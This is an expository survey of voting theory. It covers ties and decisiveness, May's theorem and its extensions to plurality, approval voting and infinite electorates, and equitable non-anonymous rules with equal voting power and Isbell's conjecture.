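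Adding these two ratios to the list would not help, because changing the relative sizes of the two cycles can produce the same tie at any ratio between 1/2 and 2, and no finite list contains them all. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a in such a profile leaves the number of ballots of each kind unchanged, so any anonymous and neutral rule, not only these two, must return all three alternatives. Read literally, the condition is therefore incompatible with anonymity and neutrality when voters may submit any ranking.

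The definition in Dasgupta and Maskin's 2020 paper avoids this difficulty by treating the shares of voters with each ranking as coordinates and requiring the profiles with ties to have zero volume. Plurality, Borda's rule and minimax all meet the condition, because a tie requires two quantities to be exactly equal, and a slight change in the shares will usually make them unequal. Copeland's rule fails because small changes to the percentage example leave the cycle and the tie in place. With three alternatives and equally likely rankings, it would tie in 8.8 per cent of large elections.

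| Rule | Quasi-resolute | Resolvable | Ties have zero volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | No | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | Only if ballots may contain ties | Yes |

### A demand of fairness or of practice

Dasgupta and Maskin consider it reasonably uncontroversial that an election should have a clear winner, but they accept that some other public decisions could be made by choosing randomly among several winners. Whether a group needs a single winner depends on what it is choosing, since only one person can be mayor but a committee can put two candidates on a shortlist.

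One reason for decisiveness is practical, since only one candidate can become mayor. But suppose ten voters split evenly between candidates x and y. The supporters of x have no complaint against a rule that returns both, but they might well complain about one that returned only y. Because the voters' preferences do not determine who should win, it is more reasonable to require a single outcome from the whole procedure, including any tie-breaking, than from F itself.

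Sometimes it is better not to decide. American juries must be unanimous to convict or acquit someone of a serious crime, so a jury that divides eleven to one is hung and returns no verdict. This rule satisfies egalitarianism, since it treats jurors alike, neutrality, since it treats verdicts alike, and unanimity, since it follows the jurors when they all agree, but it is not decisive. Scotland's rule that conviction takes ten votes always produces a verdict, but it violates neutrality. A hung jury at least shows that the evidence did not persuade everyone, and the prosecution can retry the case before a different jury. Meanwhile the accused still faces the charge, perhaps in prison, so a hung jury does not serve both sides equally.

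A rule that often fails to decide also gives power to anyone who benefits from delay. Moldova's parliament needed 61 of its 101 members to elect a president. In 2009 the Communists held 60 seats, and their opponents boycotted the vote to force a new parliamentary election. After losing their majority in that election, the Communists used the same tactic, and the country had no permanent president until 2012. Fairness is therefore an indirect reason for wanting ties to be rare and for settling in advance how to break them.

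In 2017 two candidates for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates tied at 11,608 votes each, after judges accepted one disputed ballot. Control of the chamber depended on the seat, which the state awarded by drawing a name from a bowl. If officials had been free to choose a tie-breaking method after seeing the result, each party would have had a reason to prefer one that favoured its own candidate.

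Reducing the number of ties can also have a drawback. *Split Cycle* compares its method with Beat Path, which also lets one alternative defeat another indirectly, through a chain of majorities. In simulations with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, Split Cycle left ties in only about 1 per cent more profiles. Beat Path's choice set is never larger than Split Cycle's and is sometimes smaller. In over half of the sampled seven-candidate profiles where it was smaller, Beat Path had dropped a candidate who would have won without some newcomer in the race, even though a majority preferred the dropped candidate to the newcomer. Someone who thinks such a newcomer should not affect the first candidate's chances would do better to accept the tie. Holliday and colleagues prove that no anonymous and neutral rule for four or more candidates can both be quasi-resolute and always avoid this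 kind of interference.

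## Two alternatives: May's theorem on majority rule

When a group chooses between only two alternatives, x and y, majorities cannot form a cycle, and counting votes is the obvious procedure. In 1952 May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the alternatives alike and lets any single voter break a tie.

### May's four conditions

Each vote Dᵢ and the group's verdict take the value 1 for x, −1 for y, and 0 for indifference or a tie. A rule is a function f from the list of votes to the verdict. Let N(1), N(0) and N(−1) be the numbers of votes with each value. Simple majority rule returns 1 if N(1) > N(−1), −1 if N(1) < N(−1), and 0 if the two are equal. Indifferent voters do not count towards either side, so x wins by three votes to two even if 95 other voters are indifferent.

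Hansen states the four conditions as follows.

- Always decisive: f returns exactly one of 1, 0 and −1 for every list of votes.
- Egalitarian: f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(D_p(1), …, D_p(n)) for every permutation p of the voters.
- Neutral: f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- Positively responsive: if f(D₁, …, Dₙ) is 0 or 1, and one voter changes Dᵢ to a higher value while all other votes stay the same, f then returns 1.

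Positive responsiveness requires that if x is already winning, it still wins after a voter moves towards x. It also requires that any such move break a tie between x and y in favour of x, even if the voter only goes from preferring y to being indifferent. The condition is stated only for x, but neutrality extends it to y.

### The proof

Since f is egalitarian, its value depends only on the three counts. Suppose first that N(1) = N(−1). Reversing every vote swaps these two equal counts, so the value of f stays the same. But by neutrality, the reversal also negates the value. The value must therefore be 0, which is a tie.

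Suppose x leads by m votes. If m of x's supporters became indifferent, the two sides would be equal and the result would be a tie. Let these voters return to x one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first to return makes x the winner, and x remains the winner as the others follow. So x wins whenever it has more votes than y. If y has more votes, x would win if every vote were reversed, so by neutrality y wins the original vote. Hence f is majority rule. Conversely, majority rule satisfies all four conditions.

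Counting the possible rules for three voters shows how many each condition eliminates. Each voter can prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent, so there are 3³ = 27 lists of votes and 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, rules that are always decisive. An egalitarian rule depends only on how many voters hold each of the three positions. There are ten such combinations, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of the rules are egalitarian. If the rule is also neutral, it must produce a tie in the two combinations where x and y have equal support. The other eight form four pairs that differ only by swapping x and y, and the result for one member of a pair determines the result for the other. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 rules, and positive responsiveness eliminates all of them except majority rule.

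This proof relies on indifferent voters. If three people must each vote for x or y, the vote cannot be tied, so the argument has no starting point. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give a proof that does not need indifferent voters. They also assume less, requiring only that a winning or tied alternative win alone after a voter who ranked it last switches to ranking it first. Suppose x leads by two votes to one, but y wins or ties. If one of x's supporters switches to y, then y must win alone. But this is the original situation with x and y exchanged, so x must win or tie, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any lead.

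The theorem can fail if some divisions of the vote never occur. Suppose four people must vote for x or y and never split two to two, and a rule picks a winner only if the vote is unanimous and returns a tie at three to one. Changing one vote in a three-to-one split produces either a unanimous vote for the leader or the split that never occurs, so the rule satisfies positive responsiveness even though it is not majority rule. Horan and colleagues handle such cases by requiring the rule to respond when several voters change at once. Two voters can turn a three-to-one vote for y into a three-to-one vote for x, and this rule fails the stronger test because it returns a tie both times.

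### Unanimity as a consequence

May did not need to assume unanimity. If all n voters prefer x, x wins by n votes. Majority rule even satisfies strong Pareto, since x wins if one voter prefers it and everyone else is indifferent.

Neutrality and positive responsiveness guarantee that a rule follows unanimous preferences, even if voters are not treated equally. When everyone is indifferent, neutrality forces a tie. By positive responsiveness, x then wins as soon as one person votes for it and keeps winning as others join. Majority rules with unequal positive weights therefore follow unanimous preferences too. Neutrality is needed, however, because a rule that chooses x regardless of the votes is decisive, egalitarian and positively responsive, but chooses x even when everyone prefers y.

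### The independence of the conditions

No three of May's conditions imply the fourth. Each rule in this table violates one condition and satisfies the others.

| Condition violated | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always decisive | Majority rule with no provision for equal votes | The rule gives no verdict on one vote each |
| Egalitarian | Majority rule with weights of 2, 1 and 1 | The votes (1, −1, −1) tie, but y wins with (−1, 1, −1) |
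| Neutral | Majority rule, with x winning all ties | x wins with (1, −1) and also with (−1, 1) |
| Positively responsive | Either alternative needs two-thirds of all voters, and otherwise they tie | With nine voters, a tie at four to five remains a tie at five to four |

The weighted rule returns the sign of 2D₁ + D₂ + D₃. Reversing every vote negates this sum, so the rule is neutral. Moving any vote towards x increases the sum, so the rule is positively responsive.

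The two-thirds rule in the table sets the same threshold for both alternatives. Hansen's two-thirds rule sets a high threshold only for x, so it is not neutral. It is positively responsive, however, because one changed vote always breaks a tie.

According to Gammie, May published a stronger result in 1953. For any selection of the four conditions, some rule satisfies them and violates all the rest. For example, dictatorship is always decisive and neutral but neither egalitarian nor positively responsive. It is not positively responsive because, if the dictator is indifferent, the result is a tie that no other voter can break.

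Hoots and Powers (2015), in *Anonymous and positively responsive aggregation rules*, characterise the rules that remain possible without neutrality. Such a rule sets a threshold of votes for x for each number of votes for y. Alternative x loses below the threshold and wins above it, and a tie is possible only at the threshold. Hansen's two-thirds rule and the rule under which x wins all ties are both of this kind.

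### Weakening positive responsiveness

Positive responsiveness is demanding in a large electorate. If a million voters are tied between x and y, and one of them goes from preferring y to being indifferent, x must win. The condition would be unsuitable for a criminal trial, where a group should act only on strong evidence. It is more reasonable when the votes are the only reason for choosing either alternative, because then even a small lead is a reason to choose one of them, and no other reason counts against it.

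A weaker condition, monotonicity, requires that moving a vote towards x never make the verdict worse for x. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, calls this condition "positive responsiveness", although it allows a tie to remain a tie when a vote moves towards x. Suppose nine people must each vote for x or y. Six rules are then anonymous, neutral and monotonic. Five of them each set a different threshold for winning, from five votes to nine, and return a tie if neither alternative reaches it. The sixth always returns a tie.

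Among anonymous, neutral and monotonic rules, majority rule produces the fewest ties. Suppose x has more votes than y, but such a rule chooses y. If enough of x's supporters switch to y, the vote totals swap, so anonymity and neutrality require x to win. But x has only lost votes, so monotonicity does not allow its position to improve. The rule must therefore choose x or return a tie, which means it can differ from majority rule only by adding ties.

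Manning includes this result in a version of May's theorem. Horan and colleagues call it an appealing alternative to the original and were surprised to find no earlier reference to it. The result is the better argument for a group that has to act, because it has a practical reason to avoid ties but may have no view about how much power a single voter should have over them.

### When ties are forbidden

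With two voters, a strictly decisive rule, one that never declares a tie, cannot be both anonymous and neutral. Let voter 1 prefer x and voter 2 prefer y, and suppose F chooses x. If the voters exchange ballots, anonymity requires F to choose x again. But swapping the names x and y in the original profile produces the same exchanged ballots, so neutrality requires F to choose y, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if F chooses y at first.

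The proof applies to any even number of voters, since they can split equally. It does not use unanimity or positive responsiveness, so giving up those conditions would not help. A group with an even number of members that must always decide has to treat some voters or alternatives unequally. For example, giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity, and keeping the status quo in a tie violates neutrality. Some other rules treat voters more equally than a casting vote does.

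An odd number of voters can also split equally if some abstain. But if the number is odd and everyone must vote for x or y, majority rule is anonymous, neutral, unanimous and decisive. With three or more alternatives, an odd number of voters is not enough to prevent an equal split.

Other rules besides majority rule satisfy these four conditions. With three voters, a rule could follow a unanimous vote but let a lone dissenter prevail over the other two. Seven voters can split six to one, five to two or four to three, and a rule can favour either the larger or the smaller side in each case, so 2³ = 8 rules satisfy all four conditions. Only majority rule is also monotonic. For example, if an alternative won with two votes against five, neutrality would require it to lose with five against two, so gaining three votes would make it lose.

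### What the theorem justifies

Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, describe how widely political theorists use May's theorem. Robert Dahl includes it among his four justifications for majority rule, and William Riker treats it as an argument he needs to answer in his case against populist democracy.

May concluded that any other rule must sometimes give no definite result, favour one person, favour one alternative or fail to respond positively to people's preferences. The theorem therefore helps identify what a proposed rule gives up. Someone who wants a two-thirds threshold for constitutional amendments, for example, has to defend partiality towards the existing constitution. The theorem does not show that this partiality is unjustified. Goodin and List themselves exempt decisions where unequal treatment may be justified, such as those of some expert panels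 and juries.

May's model also cannot represent how strongly people prefer one alternative to the other, so his conditions do not imply that strength of preference is irrelevant.

Suppose voters could instead enter any whole number from −10 to 10, and the group followed the sign of the total. This rule satisfies natural versions of all four conditions, but majority rule is no longer positively responsive. If one voter enters 3 and another enters −3, the alternatives tie, and under majority rule they still tie if the first voter raises 3 to 5. May's conditions therefore support majority rule only if there is already a good reason to use ballots that ignore intensity. One such reason is that voters could easily exaggerate.

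The theorem is also limited because it takes the pair of alternatives as given. Goodin and List note that real choices rarely involve only two options, and that when they do, an undemocratic process has often eliminated the others. In a Condorcet cycle, whoever chooses which two alternatives to put to the vote can make any alternative in the cycle win, even though the group follows majority rule.

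Dasgupta and Maskin defend majority rule by looking beyond single pairs. They ask which restrictions on voters' rankings ensure that a rule produces a transitive group ranking. In a large population, a restriction that makes at least one anonymous and neutral rule satisfying the Pareto condition transitive also makes majority rule transitive. For any rule other than majority rule, there is some restriction under which majority rule is transitive and the other rule is not. Majority rule therefore avoids cycles under a wider range of restrictions than any other such rule.

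### Infinitely many voters

*May's Theorem with an Infinite Population* (Fey 2002) extends the theorem to an infinite electorate, which could represent, for example, all future generations. If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every third voter prefers y while the rest prefer x, then x seems to have twice as much support. But both groups are infinite, so we can match their members one to one and exchange their ballots, which reverses the profile. If anonymity covers every such exchange, then anonymity and neutrality force a tie. The same is true if only every millionth voter prefers y.

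One extra vote for x still leaves infinitely many voters on each side, so the tie remains and positive responsiveness fails. Full anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness are therefore incompatible when there are infinitely many voters.

Restricting anonymity to exchanges among finitely many voters makes it too weak, because it then permits rules under which the even-numbered voters defeat the odd-numbered ones, or under which an arbitrarily small share of the electorate defeats everyone else. Fey chooses an intermediate version, which also allows rearrangements of infinitely many voters if the share of the first n voters who move to places after the nth approaches zero as n grows.

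Fey measures support for x by the share of the first n voters who prefer it, in the limit as n grows. He also relaxes positive responsiveness, so that a tie has to break only when a positive share of the electorate changes its vote. With neutrality, these conditions imply that x wins if its limiting share is above one half, loses if it is below, and ties if it is exactly one half. They do not settle every case in which the share has no limit, which can happen when x's supporters come in ever longer blocks and the share keeps swinging between one-third and two-thirds.

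The order of the voters matters under this rule. If the odd-numbered voters prefer x and the even-numbered ones prefer y, the result is a tie. But if we list the same people in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, x has a share of two-thirds and wins. Generations have a natural order, so Fey's approach makes sense for them. Where the numbering is arbitrary, the rule doesn't seem to treat voters equally.

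### Plurality and approval voting

Arrow observed that when there are more than two alternatives, many rules satisfy May's conditions, including plurality and rules that add up rank scores. To single out one rule, an extension of the theorem has to restrict the ballots or add conditions.

Goodin and List prove that if each voter can vote for only one alternative or abstain, plurality is the only rule that satisfies May's conditions. Suppose a has three votes and b has five, but a wins or ties. If two of b's supporters switch to a, then a must win alone. But a and b have now swapped vote totals, so neutrality requires b to win or tie, which is a contradiction. The winner must therefore have the most votes. If several alternatives share the highest total, exchanging their names does not change the counts, so they must all tie.

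Gammie points out that this follows from a version of May's theorem due to Sen. A vote for a is equivalent to a ranking with a first and all the other alternatives tied below it. More voters then prefer a to b exactly when a has more votes than b, so majority rule and plurality agree. Majorities cannot form a cycle on these ballots, although they might if voters could express their full preferences.

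The restriction can hide important information. In the original seven-voter election, for example, plurality chose a although four voters ranked it last. Goodin and List reply that such cases are an objection to the ballots, and that plurality is the best way to count ballots that record only first choices. This is correct, but it doesn't support plurality when a group is free to collect more information.

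With full rankings, plurality also fails the version of positive responsiveness that Horan and colleagues use. Suppose a and b tie under plurality, and a voter who ranks c first moves a from third place to second, above b. The condition requires this change to eliminate b, but the first places are the same, so the tie remains.

Goodin and List obtain a similar result for approval voting, but they have to strengthen anonymity. Suppose three voters approve of both a and b, and two approve only of c. Approval voting returns a tie between a and b, with three votes each. Another rule gives each voter one vote and divides it equally among the alternatives they approve of, so a and b get 1.5 votes each and c wins with 2. Both rules satisfy May's original conditions. The stronger anonymity condition requires the result to stay the same when voters exchange their approvals of one alternative but keep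 their approvals of the others, which excludes the second rule.

### Three or more alternatives with full rankings

Horan and colleagues keep full rankings and add a condition called Nash independence, which requires that removing unchosen alternatives not change the choice. Borda's rule violates this condition, as does any other rule that gives more points for each higher place. For example, suppose three voters rank the alternatives bac, two acb, one abc and one cba. Alternatives a and b have three first places each, but a has three second places and b only two, so a wins under any such rule. Removing c changes the winner to b, which beats a by four votes to three.

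Combined with Nash independence, May's theorem also constrains choices from sets of more than two alternatives. Suppose w is the Condorcet winner, but F chooses only v. If we remove every alternative except v and w, Nash independence requires F to choose v again, while May's theorem requires it to choose w. Horan and colleagues extend this argument to every other possible choice. When voters have strict rankings and there is a Condorcet winner, only the rule that chooses the Condorcet winner satisfies both May's conditions and Nash independence.

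This result does not extend much further. Suppose the rule must also handle profiles where raising one alternative on one ballot would create a Condorcet winner. With at least three voters and three alternatives, no rule then satisfies all the conditions, unless there are exactly three of each and all rankings are strict. In that case, choosing the Smith set works, because a tie occurs only in a Condorcet cycle, where raising any alternative on one ballot makes it the Condorcet winner.

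Holliday and Pacuit add conditions about what happens when voters or alternatives join an election.

- Positive involvement: if F chooses a, it still chooses a after a new voter arrives who ranks a first.
- Near immunity to spoilers: if a would win alone without b, and would also beat b in a two-way race, then b's presence cannot make a lose unless b itself wins.
- Homogeneity: duplicating every ballot does not make any winner lose.
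- Block preservation: adding one ballot of each possible strict ranking does not make any winner lose.

They prove that, with two or three alternatives, any rule satisfying both these conditions and May's chooses only minimax winners, the alternatives whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. The earlier cycle, with 35 ballots abc, 33 bca and 32 cab, illustrates the main steps of the proof. The margins are 34 for a over b, 36 for b over c and 30 for c over a, so minimax chooses a.

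The conditions first imply that a Condorcet winner must win alone. Suppose F chooses c in the example. If 35 voters with the ranking cba join, positive involvement requires F to keep choosing c. But b then beats both a and c by one vote, so b must win alone. Suppose instead that F chooses b, and 31 voters with the ranking bac join. Then F must keep choosing b, but a beats b by three votes and c by one, so a must win alone. Both assumptions lead to contradictions, so F must choose only a in the example.

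Anonymity is unnecessary for this theorem, because the other conditions ensure that the majority's choice wins whenever one of two alternatives has more votes. Near immunity to spoilers is essential, because Borda's rule satisfies all the other conditions. The argument for choosing minimax over Borda's rule therefore depends on how important it is to prevent losing candidates from changing the result.

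## Equal roles and equal power without anonymity

With two alternatives and an even number of voters, no decisive rule is both anonymous and neutral. Giving the chair a casting vote breaks ties but gives the chair more power than anyone else. But anonymity is a stronger condition than equality between individuals, and some rules violate it without putting any voter in a better position than another.

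### A majority of group majorities

Suppose nine voters form three groups, with voters 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Each group chooses between x and y by majority, and the alternative that wins in at least two groups wins overall.

If voters 1 to 5 support x and voters 6 to 9 support y, x wins the first group by three to nil and the second by two to one, so x wins overall. If voters 5 and 9 then exchange ballots, y wins both the second and the third group by two to one. Now y wins overall, although x still has five of the nine votes, so the rule is not anonymous.

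Yet every voter has the same kind of position. Voters 1 and 2 can always exchange ballots without changing the result, because they belong to the same group. Voters 1 and 4 belong to different groups, but the result stays the same if the whole first group exchanges ballots with the second. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some permutation of the voters takes v to w and never changes the result. Anonymity requires that no permotation ever change the result. Only 1,296 of the 362,880 permutations of nine voters never change the group rule's result, but these are enough to take any voter to any other.

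If you chose your own place in the nine-voter rule and an opponent then assigned everyone else's, you would have no reason to prefer one place to another. You might still care who joined your group, whereas under an anonymous rule you would have no reason to care about anyone's place.

The groups must be equal in size. If 1,000 voters form two groups of one and a third group of 998, the two voters in the single-member groups can together decide every outcome. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States use variations of the group rule. Real constituencies differ in size, though, so these systems are at best approximately equitable.

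Packel (1980), in *Transitive Permutation Groups and Equipotent Voting Rules*, had already proposed this idea as an alternative to anonymity, under the name "equipotency". He showed that if equipotency replaces anonymity in May's theorem, majority rule is no longer the only rule that satisfies the conditions.

### Winning coalitions

A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree. When there are only two alternatives, a decisive coalition is usually called a winning coalition. Any two winning coalitions must share a member, since otherwise one could vote for x and the other for y.

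With nine voters, a winning coalition needs at least five members under majority rule but only four under the group rule, two in each of two groups. With 99 groups of 101 voters, a coalition of 51 voters in each of 50 groups can win, and it contains only 2,550 of the 9,999 voters, about a quarter of the electorate.

With more levels, an even smaller share of the voters can win. Suppose 729 voters form groups of three, these groups form larger groups of three, and so on for six levels, with a majority vote at each level. A winning coalition needs two of the three parts at every level, so it can have as few as 2⁶ = 64 members, compared with 365 under majority rule. In general, with n voters, this arrangement allows winning coalitions of about n^0.63 members. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that no equitable rule built entirely from levels of majority votes can have smaller winning coalitions.

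#### Rows and columns

Other equitable rules allow smaller winning coalitions. Suppose 100 voters sit in a square of ten rows and ten columns. If all the members of some row and some column vote for the same alternative, it wins. Otherwise the majority decides. A row and a column have one member in common, so together they form a winning coalition of 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 voters, whereas majority rule requires 51.

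The rule never produces contradictory results, because a row that votes entirely for x shares a voter with every column, so no column can vote entirely for y. The rule is equitable because rearranging the rows and columns can move any voter to any other seat. It also very rarely differs from majority rule if people vote independently. If all 100 toss fair coins, the chance that some row and some column vote entirely for the same alternative is less than 1 in 2,600.

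The square works only when n is a square number. For other electorates, Bartholdi and colleagues seat the voters in a circle and choose the alternative with the longest unbroken run of votes. If no run is longer than every other run, including runs for the same alternative, they use majority rule. Under this definition, x can lose by gaining a vote, if the extra vote gives x a second run as long as its longest and the majority supports y. Comparing the longest run for x with the longest run for y avoids the problem.

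For 100 voters, ten adjacent voters and every tenth voter around the rest of the circle again form a winning coalition of 19. They have a run of at least ten, and their opponents have no run longer than nine. For any n, this method gives a winning coalition of at most 2√n + 1 voters.

#### The lower limit

No equitable rule can have a winning coalition smaller than √n. To see why, let S be a winning coalition with s members. Any permutation that preserves the rule maps S to a winning coalition, which must share a member with S. So every such permutation maps some member of S to a member of S.

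Under an equitable rule, exactly one in n of these permutations takes a given voter v to a given voter w. There are s² ways to choose v and w from S, so at most a share s²/n of the permutations take a member of S to a member of S. Every one of them does so, which means s² must be at least n. With 100 voters, a winning coalition must therefore have at least ten members.

### Treating pairs of voters alike

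In the nine-voter rule, individual voters have equivalent positions but pairs of voters do not, because voters 1 and 2 are in the same group but voters 1 and 4 are not. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule 2-equitable if, for any two ordered pairs of voters, some permutation of the voters maps the first pair to the second without ever changing the result. The row-and-column rule also fails this test, since some pairs share a row or column and others do not.

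For almost every n, majority rule is the only rule that is 2-equitable, neutral and positively responsive. "Almost every" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers from 1 to n approaches zero as n grows. The proof starts from the fact that, for almost every n, any collection of permutations that can take every pair to every other pair generates all the even permutations, those made up of an even number of two-person swaps.

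Each voter can vote for x, vote for y or be indifferent, so among four or more voters at least two must cast the same ballot. Swapping those two voters changes nothing, and combining that swap with an odd permutation gives an even permutation with the same effect on the ballots. So if no even permutation can change the result, no permutation can. The rule is therefore anonymous, and May's theorem applies.

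One exception has seven voters, who form seven committees of three: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Every two voters serve together on exactly one committee, and every two committees share exactly one member. If a committee votes unanimously, its choice wins. When everybody votes for x or y, exactly one side contains a whole committee, so the rule is decisive. It is also 2-equitable, yet three voters can defeat four. Bartholdi and colleagues construct similar exceptions for arbitrarily large electorates.

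If the condition applies to six voters at a time instead of two, no exceptions remain among electorates of six or more. The proof depends on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took hundreds of mathematicians and thousands of papers. According to *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (Harper, 2026), a complete computer-checked proof of the classification followed in October 2026.

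### Equal power without ties

Now suppose that everyone must vote for x or y, and that the rule must be neutral, monotonic and decisive. Majority rule meets these conditions when n is odd. When n is even, anonymity is impossible, but voters might still have equal power. There are two standard measures of a voter's power.

- Shapley–Shubik index: if the voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, this is the probability that the coalition becomes a winning one when the voter in question joins.
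- Banzhaf index: if all the other voters toss fair coins, this is the probability that the voter's ballot decides the result.

In a committee of four whose chair has a casting vote, the chair and any one other member can win, as can the other three together. If members join a coalition in random order, the chair makes it a winning one by joining second or third, which happens half the time. If the other three vote by tossing coins, the chair's ballot decides the result unless all three agree, which is six of the eight cases.

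| Voter | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Each other member | 1/6 | 1/4 |

*Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) determines for which numbers of voters, n, a rule can give every voter equal power. For n greater than 1, a rule with equal Shapley–Shubik indices exists exactly when n is not a power of 2. A rule with equal Banzhaf indices exists for every n except 2, 4 and 8.

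#### Why powers of 2 cause trouble

The simplest approach for an even number n of voters is to follow the majority when there is one and to fix a winner in advance for each possible equal split. Half of all coalitions with n/2 members then win. If every voter is to belong to equally many of these winning coalitions, the ones containing any given voter must make up a quarter of all coalitions of that size.

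Six voters can form 20 coalitions of three. If half of these win and each voter belongs to the same number of winning coalitions, that number is five. With four voters, there are six coalitions of two, so the number would be one and a half, which is impossible. For even n, equal membership requires the number of half-size coalitions to be divisible by four, which is true exactly when n is not a power of 2. For every such n, Dhar and colleagues show how to choose the winning coalitions so that each voter belongs to the same number.

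This rules out only one kind of rule for powers of 2, since a rule could also let some minorities win. To cover every rule, let wₖ be the number of winning coalitions of size k that include a given voter, and let cₖ be the number of ways to choose that voter's k − 1 partners from the other n − 1 voters. Dhar and colleagues prove that the voter's Shapley–Shubik index equals

(2/n) × (w₁/c₁ + w₂/c₂ + … + wₙ/cₙ) − 1.

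In the committee of four, the chair belongs to three winning coalitions with two members, three with three members and one with all four. The sum is 3/3 + 3/3 + 1/1 = 3, and the index is (2/4) × 3 − 1 = 1/2, as before.

The indices of all n voters add up to 1, so if they are equal, each is 1/n. Twice the sum in the formula must then equal n + 1. When n is a power of 2, every cₖ is odd. If we multiply both sides by the product of all the cₖ to remove the fractions, the left side is even and the right side is odd, which is a contradiction.

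The Banzhaf index depends only on the total number of winning coalitions that include the voter, whatever their size. A voter who belongs to fewer winning coalitions of one size can make up for it by belonging to more of another size, and with 16 or more voters there are enough coalitions to do this. However, 16 voters have 12,870 coalitions of eight, which is not divisible by four, so any rule that gives them equal Banzhaf indices must sometimes let a minority win.

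Voters with equivalent roles always have equal power on both measures, but the converse is false. In *Voting Rules that are Unbiased but not Transitive-Symmetric*, Bhatnagar (2020) constructed rules that are not equitable but give every voter the same influence when all voters independently choose x with the same probability, whatever that probability is.

### A rule for six voters

Six voters can have equivalent roles without any possibility of a tie. Suppose A, B, C, D and E sit around a table in that order, and F sits in the middle. If one side has at least four votes, it wins. If the vote is three to three, F's side wins when F's two allies are neighbours at the table, and otherwise the other side wins. The winning coalitions of three are therefore

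- FAB, FBC, FCD, FDE and FEA,
- ABD, BCE, CDA, DEB and EAC.

Each voter, including F, belongs to exactly five of these ten coalitions. Moving everyone at the table one place round leaves the list unchanged, so A to E have equivalent roles. Exchanging F with A and B with E, while leaving C and D where they are, also leaves the list unchanged, so F's role is equivalent to theirs. For example, FAB becomes AFE and ABD becomes FED, which are both on the list.

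Each voter has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6 and a Banzhaf index of 5/16. If one of the six were a chair with a casting vote, the chair's Banzhaf index would be 5/8 and each other voter's would be 1/4.

Loeb and Conway named this rule "Icos" in *Voting Fairly* (2000). Its six voters correspond to the six pairs of opposite corners of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, and its ten winning triples correspond to the ten pairs of opposite faces. They also completed the count of equitable, neutral, monotonic and decisive rules for fewer than 13 voters, and the total is 207,650,662,008.

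### Which electorates allow equal roles

The American mathematician John Isbell studied such rules in the 1950s and found an exact test for whether one exists. The test uses permutation groups. A permutation group is a set of permutations that contains the reverse of each member and the result of performing any two in succession. The order of a permutation is the smallest number of times one must apply it to return everyone to their starting places.

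An equitable rule that is neutral, monotonic and decisive exists for n voters exactly when some permutation group

- can take any voter to any other, and
- contains no permutation that moves every voter and has an order of 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2.

To see why the second condition is necessary, suppose the rule were preserved by a permutation of this forbidden kind, whose cycles all have even length. Let the voters in each cycle vote alternately for x and y. Applying the permutation once switches every voter's ballot from one alternative to the other. The result must stay the same because the permutation preserves the rule, but neutrality requires it to change. With two voters, the forbidden permutation is the exchange of their ballots.

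To show that the conditions are sufficient, we start with a permutation group that meets them. If n is odd, majority rule is enough. If n is even, we let any majority win and sort the coalitions of n/2 voters into families, with two coalitions in the same family if some permutation in the group maps one to the other.

A coalition and its complement are never in the same family. A permutation that exchanged them would have only cycles of even length, and repeating it some odd number of times would produce a permutation of the forbidden kind. The families therefore come in opposing pairs, and we can let either family in each pair win. With six voters, the 20 coalitions of three form one such pair, and the Icos rule lets one of the two families win.

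#### Isbell's conjecture

The test is exact but hard to apply, because larger electorates can have a vast number of permutation groups. Isbell conjectured in 1960 that for every odd number b there is a number m(b) such that no equitable decisive rule exists for 2ᵃ × b voters when a is at least m(b).

The answer is known for the two smallest odd numbers, 1 and 3. No such rule exists for 2, 4, 8 or any larger power of 2. Doubling 3 once gives the six-voter rule, but 12, 24, 48 and so on all fail. Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud (2018), in *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces of F_qⁿ, and lower bounds in Isbell's conjecture*, describe a construction that works for at least the first two doublings of every odd number above 3. It also works for 8 × 15 = 120 voters and 16 × 31 = 496 voters, and the pattern continues indefinitely, so no single limit on doubling can apply to every odd number.

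Together with the theorems on equal power, these results settle every even electorate up to 32.

| Number of voters | Equal roles | Equal Shapley–Shubik indices | Equal Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | No | No | No |
| 16, 32 | No | No | Yes |
| 12, 24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 10, 14, 18, 20, 22, 26, 28, 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A committee of 12 can therefore give its members equal power on both measures, but it cannot give them equivalent roles without allowing ties.

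The general conjecture was still open when Harper surveyed the subject in 2026. Halpenny had proved it for primitive permutation groups, which do not preserve any division of the voters into smaller blocks of equal size. The unsolved cases therefore involve rules with some kind of committee structure, like the nine-voter rule.

### Whether small winning coalitions undermine equality

Under the row-and-column rule, 19 voters can defeat 81, so it may seem strange to call the rule equal. In an early version of their paper, Bartholdi and colleagues concluded that procedural fairness "can coexist with the empowerment of a small minority". In the final version, they add that √n can still be large. In a presidential election with 140 million voters, a winning coalition would need nearly 12,000 members.

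Bartholdi and colleagues also observe that coordinated blocs of about this size are powerful under majority rule. If 19 of 100 voters support x and the other 81 toss coins, x wins a majority vote about 98 per cent of the time.

These replies are weak because twelve thousand people are less than one in ten thousand of that electorate, and people who toss coins are not opponents. Under majority rule, 81 voters who want y can always stop the other 19, but not under the row-and-column rule.

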